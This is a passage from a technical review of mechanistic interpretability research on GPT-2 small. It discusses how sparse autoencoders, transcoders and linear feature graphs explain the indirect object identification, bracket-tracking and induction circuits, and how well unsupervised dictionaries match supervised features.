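The repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". The second altered prompt used "alongside" instead of "and" but was otherwise unchanged. The researchers scored the results on a scale where 0% is the logit difference after zeroing these outputs and 100% is the intact model's logit difference.

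| What the position signal might represent | Should it survive the three changes? | Should it survive "alongside"? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | No | Yes |
| Distance to the repetition | No | Yes |
| First or second name | Yes | Yes |
| Before or after "and" | Yes | No |
| **Measured** | **93%** | **43%** |

The 93% figure rules out absolute position and distance as the main content of the signal. It doesn't distinguish between the last two accounts, because the repeated name also kept its place in the order of names. The argument against a plain first-or-second signal therefore depends on the second test.

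Five other replacements for "and" gave similar results:

| Replacement | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| plus | 67.8% |
| with | 46.9% |
| alongside | 43.6% |
| a comma | 34.5% |
| besides | 33.2% |
| including | 28.9% |

The average is 42%, so "alongside" is typical. The word closest in meaning to "and" does the least harm, which would make sense if the features respond partly to other ways of joining two words.

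Some of the remaining 43% may have nothing to do with position. Zeroing an attention output also removes the information that a name is repeated, along with any constant part that later layers rely on, and the output from the "alongside" prompt restores both. The rest could come from a weaker signal about which name came first. Kissane and colleagues could have separated these explanations by also patching in outputs from prompts with the names in the opposite order, where the position signal points the wrong way, but they report no such comparison. The evidence is strong that "and" contributes a large part of the signal, but weaker that it determines all of it.

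### How a name mover uses the signal

The features also show how the signal affects attention. Kissane and colleagues examined one path, from the attention output of layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name mover 9.9. Leaving out LayerNorm, its contribution to the attention score is

$$x_{attn}\;W_{OV}^{8.6}\;W_{QK}^{9.9}\;x_{resid}^{T}$$

Here $x_{attn}$ is the layer 5 attention output at the second "John", and $x_{resid}$ is the residual stream at the name after "and", where head 9.9 computes its key. The researchers wrote both vectors as sums of SAE features plus an error. The product then becomes a table with one entry for each pair of features. Each entry measures how much a feature at the second "John" makes head 9.9 attend to a feature at the earlier name.

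Four query features and two key features form eight pairs that explain 62% of the variance in the table's entries over 100 prompts. All entries that involve an error term explain about 15%. The query features are the three above and feature 3047, which also marks a repeated token that followed "and". Both key features seem to mark a name after "and".

| Order | "John" earlier stood | Name after "and" | Effect on attention to that name |
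|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | After "and" | John | Lower |
| BABA | Before "and" | Mary | Higher |

Both effects favour "Mary", but only the first is inhibition. On BABA prompts, head 8.6 also directs the name mover towards the correct name, a role the label "S-inhibition" doesn't cover. Looking only at which heads are involved would not reveal this, because the same heads are involved in both orders. The analysis covers only one of many paths through the circuit and one of the two names, so it doesn't show how much the other S-inhibition heads work this way.

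### General mechanism or fit to the template?

The SAEs learned these features from ordinary web text, and the features are not specific to this task. The layer 3 feature, for example, fires on repeated words in phrases about clots, tablets and software extensions as well as on surnames. The study that combined SAEs with transcoders also found "and" features in this task, and Keith Wynroe independently made related observations. So GPT-2 small seems to keep track of words joined by "and", and the circuit uses this information.

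The circuit may not always locate names in this way. The replacement tests put activations from an "alongside" prompt into a run on an "and" prompt, where the key at "Mary" still marks a name after "and". A query signal about "alongside" might therefore fail to match it. On a prompt that contains "alongside" throughout, the queries and keys might match through other features. Kissane and colleagues do not report how well GPT-2 small performs on such prompts. If it still predicted "Mary" reliably, the dependence on "and" would be one case of a broader mechanism, or one of several mechanisms. This would be simple to test, and the test should include sentences that introduce the two names separately.

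Other studies of the circuit show that it is flexible, but they leave this question open. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added sentences to the middle of the prompt so that "Mary" also occurs more than once. The circuit as originally described looks for the repeated name, so it should fail here:

| Occurrences of "Mary" before the answer | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference |
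|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

When "Mary" appears twice, the full model still prefers "Mary" about 89% of the time. The isolated circuit does even better, but only because of how researchers test it. They ablate every path outside the circuit, so the only remaining path into the duplicate token and induction heads starts at the second "John". This hides the repetition of "Mary" and points the heads to the correct answer. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

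The "and" features could explain the model's lower score. If "John" came before "and" and "Mary" came after it, the two repeated names should activate features with opposite effects on the name movers, and head 8.6 would pass on some of both. This is a guess, because Nainani and colleagues studied attention patterns, not features. When they searched for new circuits on these prompts, they found all the same heads, with 92% and 85% of the connections shared. The heads evidently handle more than the original template, but the example prompts still join the names with "and".

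*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces IOI circuits separately for each prompt. For every head that attends from one token to another, the method looks for the contributions from earlier components that are needed to keep the attention above a threshold. It doesn't use SAEs, so it provides an independent check. In GPT-2 small, the circuits depend strongly on the order of the names, and the heads receive systematically different signals in different groups of prompts. This fits the finding that ABBA and BABA prompts use different features.

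In Pythia-160M, the circuits instead vary with smaller details of wording. Franco and colleagues also compared the task in four languages and found that the models reuse heads across languages, but the signals between them are often specific to one language. This makes it less likely that language models generally solve the task with a signal tied to the English word "and".

The later part of the circuit may be more general. In GPT-2 Medium, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) attributes part of the IOI circuit to a broader procedure for copying one item from a list of options. Inhibition heads mark the items to avoid, and mover heads copy what is left. On this view, the "and" features are one way of signaling to the mover heads which item to avoid, suited to two names in a pair. This is probably the safest reading of the GPT-2 small result too.

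### The parts that the SAEs did not explain

The duplicate token and induction heads must attend to the first "John" or the token after it, and the S-inhibition heads must attend to the second "John". Where these heads attend depends on their QK circuits, which attention output SAEs do not explain. The feature table for head 9.9 explains part of one QK circuit, but only because the SAEs happened to work at both ends of the path.

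The analysis also left the MLPs as they were. Wang and colleagues had found that the model still performs the task well when any single MLP other than MLP0 is removed, but cannot perform it when all the MLPs after MLP0 are removed together. Neither study determined what those MLPs contribute. They could, for example, help build the key features that mark a name after "and", or the information at "went" that the ABBA feature depends on.

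The name movers and negative name movers, which produce the answer, lie in layers where the SAEs were too inaccurate to use. The evidence for their role in the circuit still comes from the original head-level experiments. One of these tested copying directly and found that the name movers' OV circuits ranked the input name among the five most likely tokens more than 95% of the time.

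## Bracket, induction and name circuits with every layer replaced

Kissane and colleagues had features only for the attention layers, so they could not trace the name circuit through the MLPs, while Dunefsky and colleagues had features for the MLPs but treated each attention head as a whole. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Xuyang Ge, Fukang Zhu and colleagues at Fudan University used dictionaries of features for both kinds of layer in GPT-2 small. They traced how the model tracks brackets, performs induction and completes the name task. Their method grew out of *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which studied a model trained on the board game Othello and proposed a dictionary for every module that writes to the residual stream.

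### A graph that only adds

Ge and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of each attention layer and a transcoder for each MLP, with 24,576 features in each dictionary. (The first version of their work calls the transcoders "skip SAEs".) They also decomposed the token embeddings into features. The residual stream at any point is then a sum of feature contributions, the dictionaries' errors and the position embedding.

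The researchers fix the attention weights and LayerNorm scales, as Dunefsky and colleagues do, and leave out every feature that is inactive on the prompt. Apart from biases, each remaining feature's activation is then a weighted sum of earlier activations, so the whole graph is linear on that prompt.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that one could fix the state of an MLP's neurons in the same way, but they prefer transcoders because people can interpret a transcoder's features.

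In 8 of the 12 layers, Ge and colleagues found transcoders both sparser and more accurate than SAEs trained on the MLP's output, even though a transcoder has to imitate a computation as well as find sparse features. Shi and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed. Dunefsky and colleagues also found that transcoders match or beat SAEs, but Gemma Scope, which introduced a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, found them worse at all six layers it compared. Part of the disagreement could come from teams tuning the method they favour better than the other.

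Replacing one layer at a time gave these results:

| Dictionaries | Variance explained | Active features per token | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output SAEs | 69–92% | 23–127 | 85–99% |
| Transcoders | 73–94% | 20–95 | 77–99.7% |

The graph uses all 24 dictionaries together, so errors at many layers can affect the same circuit.

### What "no linear approximation" means

Activation patching measures a component's effect directly, by changing the component's activation and running the rest of the model again. As Anthropic points out in its March 2024 *Circuits Updates*, testing 1,000 neurons this way takes 1,000 runs. A feature graph needs many more, because the average numbers of active features in the 24 dictionaries add up to about 1,855 per token, so a 14-token name prompt would have around 26,000 feature nodes.

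Attribution patching takes less compute because it estimates all the effects from one forward pass and one backward pass. It multiplies each change in activation by a gradient, which would give the exact effect only if the rest of the model were linear.

In the graph of Ge and colleagues, the rest of the model is linear, so the gradient stays the same however much an activation changes. A node's attribution, which is again its activation times the gradient, therefore equals the exact amount by which the target would fall without that node. This is why the researchers say they need no linear approximation to get a node's causal effect.

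The claim holds for the graph. In GPT-2 small itself, removing a feature could also change the attention weights, the LayerNorm scales and which later features are active, all of which the graph treats as fixed.

Ge and colleagues see an advantage in not running ablations. Ablating a component can understate its importance because later components compensate, as the backup heads do in the name circuit. A study summarised by Anthropic found that LayerNorm alone explains about 30% of this self-repair on the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect is largest. Attributions in a fixed graph avoid the problem because nothing can compensate. They measure how much a feature contributed on a given run, whereas an ablation measures how the model performs without it, so both are useful but neither can substitute for the other.

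The gain in accuracy over attribution patching may also be small for single features. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) tested residual-stream SAE features at layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 small on 50 name prompts. For the roughly 2,500 features per layer with a measurable effect, the gradient estimates correlated at 0.9996 or higher with the results of real patching. A single feature is usually a small part of the residual stream, so the model responds almost linearly to its removal. Real patching also lets the attention weights change, while the linear graph keeps them fixed. On this task, then, the linear graph is mainly useful for showing the routes between features.

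### Pruning during the backward pass

The graph has 26,000 nodes, far too many to read. Ge and colleagues first delete every error node, because these nodes have no inputs in the graph and nobody can interpret them. They do this despite citing evidence that the errors help the model's predictions.

Later researchers mostly keep these nodes, as Ameisen and colleagues do in their attribution graphs. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) follows the same practice.

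Deleting the errors can also make the graph inconsistent with what the features would do on their own. Suppose a feature with a bias of −4 receives 3 from earlier features and 2 from errors, so it fires with strength 1. Without the errors, its input would be −1 and it would not fire, but it stays active in the graph because it was active in the original run.

The next step is hierarchical attribution, which removes features that contribute little to the target. The usual approach is to run the backward pass, compute every node's attribution, and then delete the nodes below a threshold $\tau$. Hierarchical attribution deletes them along the way:

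1. Start at the target, which has a gradient of 1, and move backwards through the graph.
2. At each node, add up the gradients that arrive from the later nodes it feeds.
3. Multiply this sum by the node's activation to get its attribution.
4. If the attribution is below $\tau$, delete the node and set its gradient to zero, so that nothing passes through it to earlier nodes.

As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 0.5, feature A has an attribution of 2, and feature B has an attribution of 0.4. An earlier feature C contributes 0.3 to the answer through A and 0.35 through B. The usual method gives C a score of 0.65 and keeps it but deletes B, so more than half of C's score comes from a path that is no longer in the circuit. Hierarchical attribution deletes B first, which lowers C's score to 0.3, so it deletes C too.

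In a linear graph, the target's value equals the sum of the attributions of its leaf nodes, which are the nodes without inputs. Once the errors are removed, the leaves are the embedding features and the position embedding. Adding up their attributions shows how much of the target the pruned graph accounts for, without running the model again.

Ge and colleagues compared the two methods on 20 name prompts at 30 levels of sparsity. Hierarchical attribution consistently recovered more of the logit with the same number of remaining nodes. They present this comparison as curves and do not state how many nodes the name circuits below contain or what share of the logit those circuits recover. Hierarchical attribution is therefore the better of the two pruning rules on this task, but the test gives little evidence of how complete the circuits are.

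Both methods need one forward and one backward pass, so the improvement takes no extra compute. The algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues takes longer because it also computes every connection. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes it as running a separate backward pass for each node to get the connections into that node. Ge and colleagues used more compute for training than for tracing. Each dictionary took 20 hours on an A100 GPU, or 480 hours for all 24 attention and MLP dictionaries, far longer than Dunefsky and colleagues needed to train their transcoders.

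Like the greedy path search of Dunefsky and colleagues, hierarchical attribution compares signed values with a positive threshold, so it deletes every node that lowers the target, no matter how strongly. It also misses features that raise the target by suppressing one of these nodes, because it deletes the suppressed node first and passes no gradient back through it.

### Brackets as a local circuit

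Ge and colleagues distinguish two kinds of circuit by where the tracing starts. A global circuit starts from the logit of a possible next token and covers the whole computation, as in the name task. A local circuit starts from a feature inside the model and explains only how that feature becomes active. SAEs make local circuits possible by supplying thousands of internal features to trace from, without anyone having to choose them in advance.

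Their example of a local circuit concerns a feature of the layer 1 attention output that is active on tokens inside square brackets. (A separate feature does the same for round brackets.) Its activation is higher when brackets are nested more deeply. The researchers traced it by hand on prompts such as

`0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4`

The circuit has only two layers. A layer 0 transcoder feature fires at each opening bracket. Head 1.1 attends to the bracket from later tokens and carries this information to them, which activates the in-bracket feature. Another layer 0 feature fires on each "]", and the same head carries that feature's contribution to later tokens with the opposite sign.

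The following table gives the contribution of the opening-bracket feature as a share of the in-bracket feature's activation. The last column follows by subtraction.

| Token | Brackets before it | From the opening-bracket feature | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One opened | 104.1% | −4.1% |
| 2 | Two opened | 102.6% | −2.6% |
| 3 | Two opened, one closed | 314.2% | −214.2% |

Head 1.1 carries 83.8% of the opening-bracket contributions on average. At the token "3", the inner bracket has closed but the outer one is still open. The positive contribution there is more than three times the activation that remains after negative contributions, mostly from the closing-bracket feature, cancel most of it.

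The researchers analysed the QK circuit of head 1.1 to explain why the head attends to brackets. The head attends to "[" and "]" whatever the current token is, mainly because of a constant bias term that matches the bracket features. Its attention to an opening bracket is strong at first and weakens as the sentence continues, so nearby brackets activate the feature more.

Ge and colleagues compare the in-bracket features to a finite state automaton, a simple machine that would track the nesting level exactly. The circuit can only approximate one, because an attention head computes a weighted average over tokens, and the weight on an opening bracket shrinks with distance even if the bracket is still open. A long passage in brackets would be a good test, because the feature should fade there while the correct nesting level stays the same.

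For induction and names, Ge and colleagues compare their results with earlier circuits of attention heads. They cite no such circuit for brackets, so the features, the role of head 1.1 and the opposite signs are all additions to that earlier work. The bracket circuit is local and ends at the feature it explains, so it shows how GPT-2 small could keep track of brackets, but not whether the model uses that feature to predict a closing bracket.

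The researchers found the role of closing brackets by inspecting direct contributions. A fully automatic search would have missed it, because hierarchical attribution would have deleted the closing-bracket feature, whose contribution is negative.

### Induction as matching and copying features

The induction example uses the prompt "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." GPT-2 splits "WebM" into "Web" and "M". At the second "Web", a feature that promotes single capital letters fires and directly raises the score of "M". Ge and colleagues traced this feature's activation, so this is another local circuit.

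The copying side starts at the first "M". Feature 88 of the layer 0 transcoder contributes 35.0% of the induction feature's activation, and the next seven contributors, from layers 0, 1 and 3, add another 33.0%. Some of these seven represent "M" itself and others represent any single capital letter. Most of the contribution from all eight features passes through head 5.1, which Kissane and colleagues also identified as an induction head.

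The matching side explains why head 5.1 attends to the first "M". The researchers split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, as Kissane and colleagues did for name mover 9.9. In the most important pairs, a feature for "Web" at the current token matches a feature at "M" indicating that the previous token was "Web". Head 2.2 writes the feature at "M". It attends to the previous token because of layer 0 attention features that collect information about position.

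Earlier work had described the two-head mechanism. The feature circuit confirms it and shows what passes between the heads. The induction head matches "Web" with "preceded by Web" and copies both a specific letter and a general category. The circuit also includes the positional features that allow head 2.2 to find the previous token.

The result is also relevant to the preference for longer matches that Kissane and colleagues found in head 5.1. Two tokens match in the WebM prompt, "in" and "Web", but Ge and colleagues report only the match on "Web" as the common element of the strongest feature pairs. Pairs for "in" could still make a smaller contribution, as they would if each matching token added to the attention score. Applying the same analysis to prompts with one, two and three matching tokens would test this directly.

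He and colleagues later used the same method of pairing query and key features in a two-layer model. They replaced its attention layers with their sparse heads and its MLPs with transcoders, and again found a clear induction circuit. They did not find more interesting circuits involving the transcoder features, and they attribute this to the small model's limited abilities.

### Names as a global circuit

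For the name task, Ge and colleagues used hierarchical attribution to trace the answer "Mary" back from its logit to the text. They compared two prompts:

- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to"
- "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to"

They first looked at which heads carry the important features, and found four groups that correspond to those of Wang and colleagues:

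| Features | Heads in the feature circuits | Also in the same group in the older circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the previous token | 2.2, 3.2, 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | 5.5, 6.9 |
| Association (which name to retrieve) | 7.3, 7.6, 8.10 | 7.3, 8.10 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9 |

Ge and colleagues describe the agreement as strong. Seven of their ten heads match the older circuit, and 4.1 may be a misprint for 4.11, a previous-token head in that circuit. Their list leaves out the duplicate token heads, S-inhibition head 8.6 and the negative name movers. The absence of the negative name movers is expected because the pruning rule removes anything that lowers the score of "Mary".

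The features themselves show a difference between the two prompts that a list of heads hides:

| Stage | "John and Mary … John" | "Mary and John … John" |
|---|---|---|
| At "Mary" | A feature marks a name that follows "and" | A feature marks the first mention of an important person or thing |
| At the token after the first "John" | This token is "and" itself | At "went", a feature indicates that two things joined by "and" came just before |
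| At the second "John" | An induction feature copies the information about "and" | An induction feature copies the information about the pair |
| At the final "to" | A feature directs attention to the name after "and" | A feature directs attention to the important first name |
| Output | Name movers copy "Mary" | Name movers copy "Mary" |

In both prompts, another feature is active on prepositions and on verbs that take an object. At the final "to", it indicates that a person or thing should come next.

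The route for "John and Mary" fits what Kissane and colleagues found with their attention SAEs. The route for "Mary and John" adds a step they had not traced, which is how information about "and" reaches "went". According to Ge and colleagues, a feature at "went" collects this information from several earlier tokens, mainly "and", and the induction heads then move it to the second "John".

The two studies emphasise different effects in this order of names. In the path Kissane and colleagues analysed, the signal lowers attention to "John", the name after "and". Ge and colleagues mostly describe features that raise attention to "Mary", though they add that the repetition of "John" suppresses the feature that would otherwise retrieve the name after "and". Both effects favour "Mary", so the accounts are compatible. A pruning method that keeps only positive contributions would probably find mainly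 the features that raise attention to "Mary".

The two routes differ because GPT-2 small has not yet seen "and" when it processes the first "Mary" in "Mary and John", so it cannot mark the name as the first of a pair. It marks the name as a likely main topic instead. Ge and colleagues note that another prominent name earlier in the text would receive the same mark, which they consider reasonable because that name could also be a correct answer. Adding such a name before the sentence and checking whether the name movers attend to it would test their account of this route.

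The two circuits overlap in Ge and colleagues' own list of features, although they say that the circuits consist of completely different features. The features for "John", "Mary" and "and", the one for "preceded by John", and the one for expecting a person or thing play the same role in both. The circuits differ in how the model marks the answer and retrieves it.

The main additions to the older circuit are a separate route for each order of names and the content of the signals along each route. The evidence for these additions is weaker than the evidence for the heads. Ge and colleagues call their interpretation "non-rigorous", base it on one prompt for each order, and do not test the features by intervening on the model. They also warn that their analysis may not carry over to other inputs. The role of "and" is the best supported part of the account because Kissane and colleagues agree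 on it, having trained separate dictionaries and run interventions that did not rely on dictionaries. The features for important first names have no comparable support.

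## Checking the dictionaries against features known to matter

Ge and colleagues could compare the attention heads they found with those in an earlier circuit, but they had no correct list of features to compare their dictionaries with. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and finding those features is the main reason to train an SAE. Researchers therefore judge dictionaries by indirect signs, such as how few features fire, how well the model predicts text with the dictionary's output spliced in, and whether the passages that activate a feature make sense to a reader. A dictionary can do well on all of these and still divide up the information differently from the model.

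Makelov and colleagues avoided this problem for one task. Earlier work had shown which facts about a prompt matter for indirect object identification, so they built a dictionary from those facts and measured how close SAEs came to it. They first released the study in May 2024, then published a revised version at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, in which they judged SAEs more favourably.

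### A dictionary built from labels

Three attributes describe the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They are the answer (Mary), the repeated name (John) and the order, meaning whether the answer comes first or second. Makelov and colleagues approximate an activation $a$ on prompt $p$ as the average activation plus one vector per attribute:

$$a(p) \approx \bar{a} + v_{answer} + v_{repeated} + v_{order}$$

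To get the vector for "the answer is Mary", they average the activation over all prompts with that answer and subtract the overall average:

$$v_{answer=Mary} = \mathbb{E}\left[a \mid answer = Mary\right] - \bar{a}$$

The subtraction works because the attributes vary independently. Prompts with the answer "Mary" have the same mix of repeated names and orders as the rest, so subtracting cancels those contributions. The researchers computed the vectors from 20,000 prompts and tested them on another 5,000.

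When the researchers instead labelled each prompt by its first, second and third names, the dictionary preserved the task poorly. But labels that pair each name with its order gave almost the same reconstructions as the three attributes above. The supervised features therefore fit the model's computation well, but they are not the only ones that do.

They also can't separate things that always occur together in the prompts, so the order vector doesn't show whether GPT-2 small tracks which name came first or which side of "and" it was on.

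### Which activations the comparison covers

Makelov and colleagues used the queries, keys, values and outputs of the 26 heads in the older circuit, at the tokens where each head performs its function in the circuit. Each of these activations is a vector of 64 numbers from a single head and has its own dictionary.

This comparison uses different activations from those the attention output SAEs use. Each head output here is one slice of the joined vector that those SAEs reconstruct, and those SAEs don't cover queries, keys or values. The comparison therefore tests the same kind of method on the same circuit, but not the dictionaries in which Kissane and colleagues found the "and" features.

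For each activation, the researchers trained SAEs on two sources of data. The task SAEs learned 1,024 features from 20,000 prompts for the name task. The general SAEs learned 8,192 features from 250 million activations on OpenWebText, a public collection of web text. Between 20% and 90% of the general SAEs' features were dead, so some of these dictionaries had far fewer than 8,192 working features.

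### Approximation

To test whether the reconstructions are sufficient, the researchers substituted them for the activations of a whole group of heads with the same job and measured the logit difference, which is about 3.3 in the intact model. To test whether they are necessary, the researchers replaced each activation with the average activation plus the reconstruction error. If the reconstruction captures everything relevant to the task, this should do as much damage as mean ablation.

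The supervised dictionaries did well on both tests with only three active features per activation. The standard task SAEs, most of which had fewer than 25 active features, were worse but still usable. The general SAEs were clearly worse than the task SAEs.

### Changing "Mary" to "Mike"

A good dictionary should also allow someone to change one attribute and leave the others alone. To change the answer from "Mary" to "Mike", the procedure is:

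1. Run GPT-2 small on the original prompt and on a copy with "Mike" in place of "Mary". Store the outputs of the name movers and backup name movers at the final token.
2. With the supervised dictionary, subtract the vector for "Mary" from each original output and add the one for "Mike".
3. With an SAE, remove some features that are active on the original prompt and add some that are active on the "Mike" prompt, changing at most $k$ features in total.
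4. Insert the edited outputs of all these heads into a run on the original prompt, and record the most likely next token.
5. Count the edit as a success if inserting the true outputs from the "Mike" prompt gives the same token.

In step 3, the researchers look for the features that bring the activation as close as possible to its value on the "Mike" prompt:

$$\min_{|R \cup A| \le k}\; \Big\lVert a_{Mary} - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i u_i + \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i u_i - a_{Mike} \Big\rVert_2$$

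Here $R$ is the set of removed features, $A$ is the set of added features, $u_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are that feature's activations on the two prompts. Trying every combination would take too long, so a greedy search picks the features.

The search ignores what the features mean, which makes it a fairer test of an SAE that groups names in unexpected ways. Suppose one feature fires for Mary or Anna and another for Mary or Kate. Neither stands for Mary alone, but removing both would remove the name Mary. Makelov and colleagues think their SAEs mostly learned overlapping groups like these.

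Edit accuracy alone could reward a useless dictionary. With about 100,000 features, an SAE could have one for every combination of two names and an order. Swapping a single feature would then give a perfect edit, but it would replace the entire reconstruction. The researchers therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction $\hat{a}$ an edit removes. A feature with activation $f_i$ has the weight

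$$\frac{(f_i u_i)\cdot(\hat{a}-b_{dec})}{\lVert \hat{a}-b_{dec}\rVert_2^2}$$

and the weights of all active features sum to 1. In an invented case with three perpendicular contributions of lengths 3, 2 and 1, the weights are 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14. Removing the longest removes 64% of the reconstruction, which is acceptable if the supervised vector for "Mary" has a similar share.

| Dictionary | Features changed | Result |
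|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1 removed, 1 added | Matches the true replacement in over 80% of cases |
| Standard task SAE | 2, 4 or 6 in total | Changes the order, but the answer only to a small extent |
| General SAE | Often 32 or more | Has a noticeable effect, but often by replacing nearly the whole reconstruction |

As a control, the researchers trained task SAEs with decoder vectors frozen at their random starting values, so that each reconstruction was a sum of random directions. The general SAEs did only about as well as this control. The normal task SAEs did much better, which shows that they had learned useful directions.

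The test provides little information about the repeated name. Replacing "John" with another name throughout the prompt leaves "Mary" as the right answer, so making no edit often scores almost as well as making a correct one.

### Do the features have readable meanings?

To test interpretability, Makelov and colleagues compared the prompts on which a feature fires with simple descriptions, such as "the answer is Mary", "the answer comes second" or a list of several names. They scored each match with F1, which combines precision (how often the description holds when the feature fires) and recall (how often the feature fires when the description holds). An F1 of 0.8 means both are at least 0.67.

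Even the general SAEs had many features with high scores, and the descriptions fit the known roles of the heads. Name mover outputs, for example, contain features for particular answers. One feature for answers that start with "E" also fires in ordinary web text just before words that start with "E". In the task SAEs, keeping only the readable features, those with an F1 of at least 0.6, often preserved much of the model's performance.

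The general SAEs thus have readable features for this task but give poor control over it. A person can correctly describe when a feature fires even if other features or the error also carry much of the same information.

### A strong attribute can hide a weaker one

The queries of name mover 10.0 contain information about all three attributes. Ablating either the answer or the repeated name from these queries changes the logit difference by about 0.5, so the two matter about equally. Yet the task SAEs learned features for most answers but very few repeated names. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion.

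The problem remained even though Makelov and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty a hundredfold, used up to 8,192 features, and trained on 100,000 prompts, more than the number of possible combinations of the attributes. At the best penalty, they found a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 81–85% of the answers, but for only 5–10% of the repeated names.

The supervised vectors for answers are slightly longer on average, which suggested that length affects which attribute an SAE learns. To test this, the researchers subtracted a growing fraction of the answer vectors from the activations and trained new SAEs. These SAEs learned more features for repeated names and fewer for answers, so length does have an effect.

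To see whether length is enough on its own, they built a toy model in which each activation is the sum of two random vectors,

$$a = u_i + v_j$$

with average lengths copied from the real answer and repeated-name vectors. SAEs easily learned a feature for each longer vector and had more trouble with the shorter ones. But this gap appeared only at a strict F1 threshold of about 0.9 and disappeared at lower ones, while the gap in GPT-2 small is large even at 0.5. Something besides average length probably contributes to the real case.

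### One attribute can split into many features

Order has only two values, so two features should be enough to represent it. In the same queries of head 10.0, the task SAEs often used ten or more, which the researchers call over-splitting. Each feature fired on a small group of prompts with the same order. The groups hardly overlapped, and the researchers could find no meaning in them.

Chance in training does not fully explain it, since SAEs with different random starts or different training prompts learned order features that were more alike than chance would predict. The toy model for this problem draws each activation from one of two overlapping clouds of points:

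$$x = \pm\mu + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is a fixed vector of length 2, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise in 100 dimensions. The obvious dictionary has one feature for $+\mu$ and one for $-\mu$, and an SAE with only two features learns it at suitable penalties. But an SAE with 1,000 randomly constructed features has a lower training loss at every penalty the researchers tried, even in their estimate for unlimited data.

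On average, $\mu$ contributes 4 to the squared length of an activation and the noise contributes 100, so the two-feature dictionary leaves most of the activation unexplained. Extra features can reconstruct some of the noise, which may explain the over-splitting. A larger dictionary or more data would not necessarily fix this, because the training loss itself can favour over-splitting.

### The follow-up

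The first study had an obvious weakness, which was that the researchers had not tried hard to train good SAEs for the editing test. Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, addressed this directly. An accompanying post, *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), describes three changes:

- **Training:** Makelov reset dead features in two stages and adjusted the learning rate during training.
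- **Design:** He added gated SAEs, which decide whether a feature fires separately from how strongly, and TopK SAEs, which here kept only the three most active features, to match the three attributes.
- **Selection:** For the standard and gated SAEs, he initially chose the penalty and training checkpoint that brought edited activations closest to the true ones. For the comparison with TopK, he used only the last stage of training.

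Every edit changed just two features, as the supervised edits do. Gated SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary and TopK SAEs generally did better, while standard SAEs remained well behind. The abstract's claim that TopK SAEs "almost match" supervised features is more accurate than the title's claim that SAEs "match" them, since the best SAE edits still tended to remove more of the reconstruction than the supervised edits did. A replication published on Transformer Circuits, Anthropic's interpretability site, also found that gated and TopK SAEs clearly beat standard ones on sparsity and reconstruction error.

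This result answers the criticism that SAEs cannot separate the attributes precisely enough to edit one at a time, because much of the earlier gap came from the design of the SAEs and how the researchers selected them. The result does not answer the criticism about training data, because Makelov again trained every SAE on prompts for the name task. The selection also used the attribute labels, which researchers do not have for an unfamiliar behaviour.

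Edits with gated SAEs worked better than edits with standard ones, even though the gated SAEs' features were somewhat less similar to the supervised vectors, so good editing did not require the same features as the supervised dictionary. Similarity was low for order in both kinds of SAE, which Makelov and his co-authors attribute to feature splitting.

The 2025 version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues includes the new designs and adds two other tasks. On the greater-than task, with start years from 1701 to 1720, they swapped two features in the outputs of seven heads. With the edit, the result matched the true replacement 90% of the time, compared with 38% without it. These SAEs used the older, standard design, so that design can do well on a simpler task, but they too were trained on task data.

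The other task is closer to how people normally use SAEs. A small model trained on children's stories reads that a child loves an animal and a sport, and must continue "really loved both". Changing up to eight features in TopK SAEs trained on the model's general data did not achieve the full effect of the supervised edit. These SAEs had 32 or 64 active features per token, so eight may have been too few, but the result suggests that better designs alone do not remove the problem with general training data.

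### Using unsupervised features in circuits

The circuits in Kissane et al., Dunefsky et al. and Ge et al. all use dictionaries trained on general text, the setting with the weakest results here. These results don't refute the circuits, because their dictionaries cover whole layers instead of single heads, and none of these studies applied the editing test to transcoders. Interventions that didn't use SAEs also support the role of "and".

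Occlusion matters most when a circuit seems to lack something. The model may use the repeated name even if the dictionary has no feature for it. An attribution graph would then leave this information in an error node, or omit it if the researchers delete those nodes, as Ge and colleagues do.

Feature splitting makes it risky to count the nodes in a graph, because ten features could represent a single two-valued attribute. Ablating only one of them would then make the attribute look unimportant on most prompts.

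*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, so someone still has to find the right probes. In the follow-up, when Makelov chose features by how well they matched a description such as "the answer is Mary", edits worked noticeably less well than when the search covered all active features. People who draw circuits also rely on such descriptions, so a readable circuit may omit features that the model needs.

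A direct test would use the public attention output SAEs at layers 5 and 6 to change the name order represented in the activations, then compare the result with a supervised edit of the same activations. If swapping a few "and" features had nearly the same effect as the supervised edit, those features would carry most of the order signal. If it took dozens of features, the published circuit would show only part of that signal.

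## What the replacements leave out: reconstruction error and fixed attention patterns

The feature circuits leave out the part of GPT-2 small's activations that the dictionaries fail to reconstruct. They also leave out how each head's attention weights are computed, because the tracing methods treat those weights as fixed. A circuit diagram can therefore look complete even when much of the behaviour depends on something it omits.

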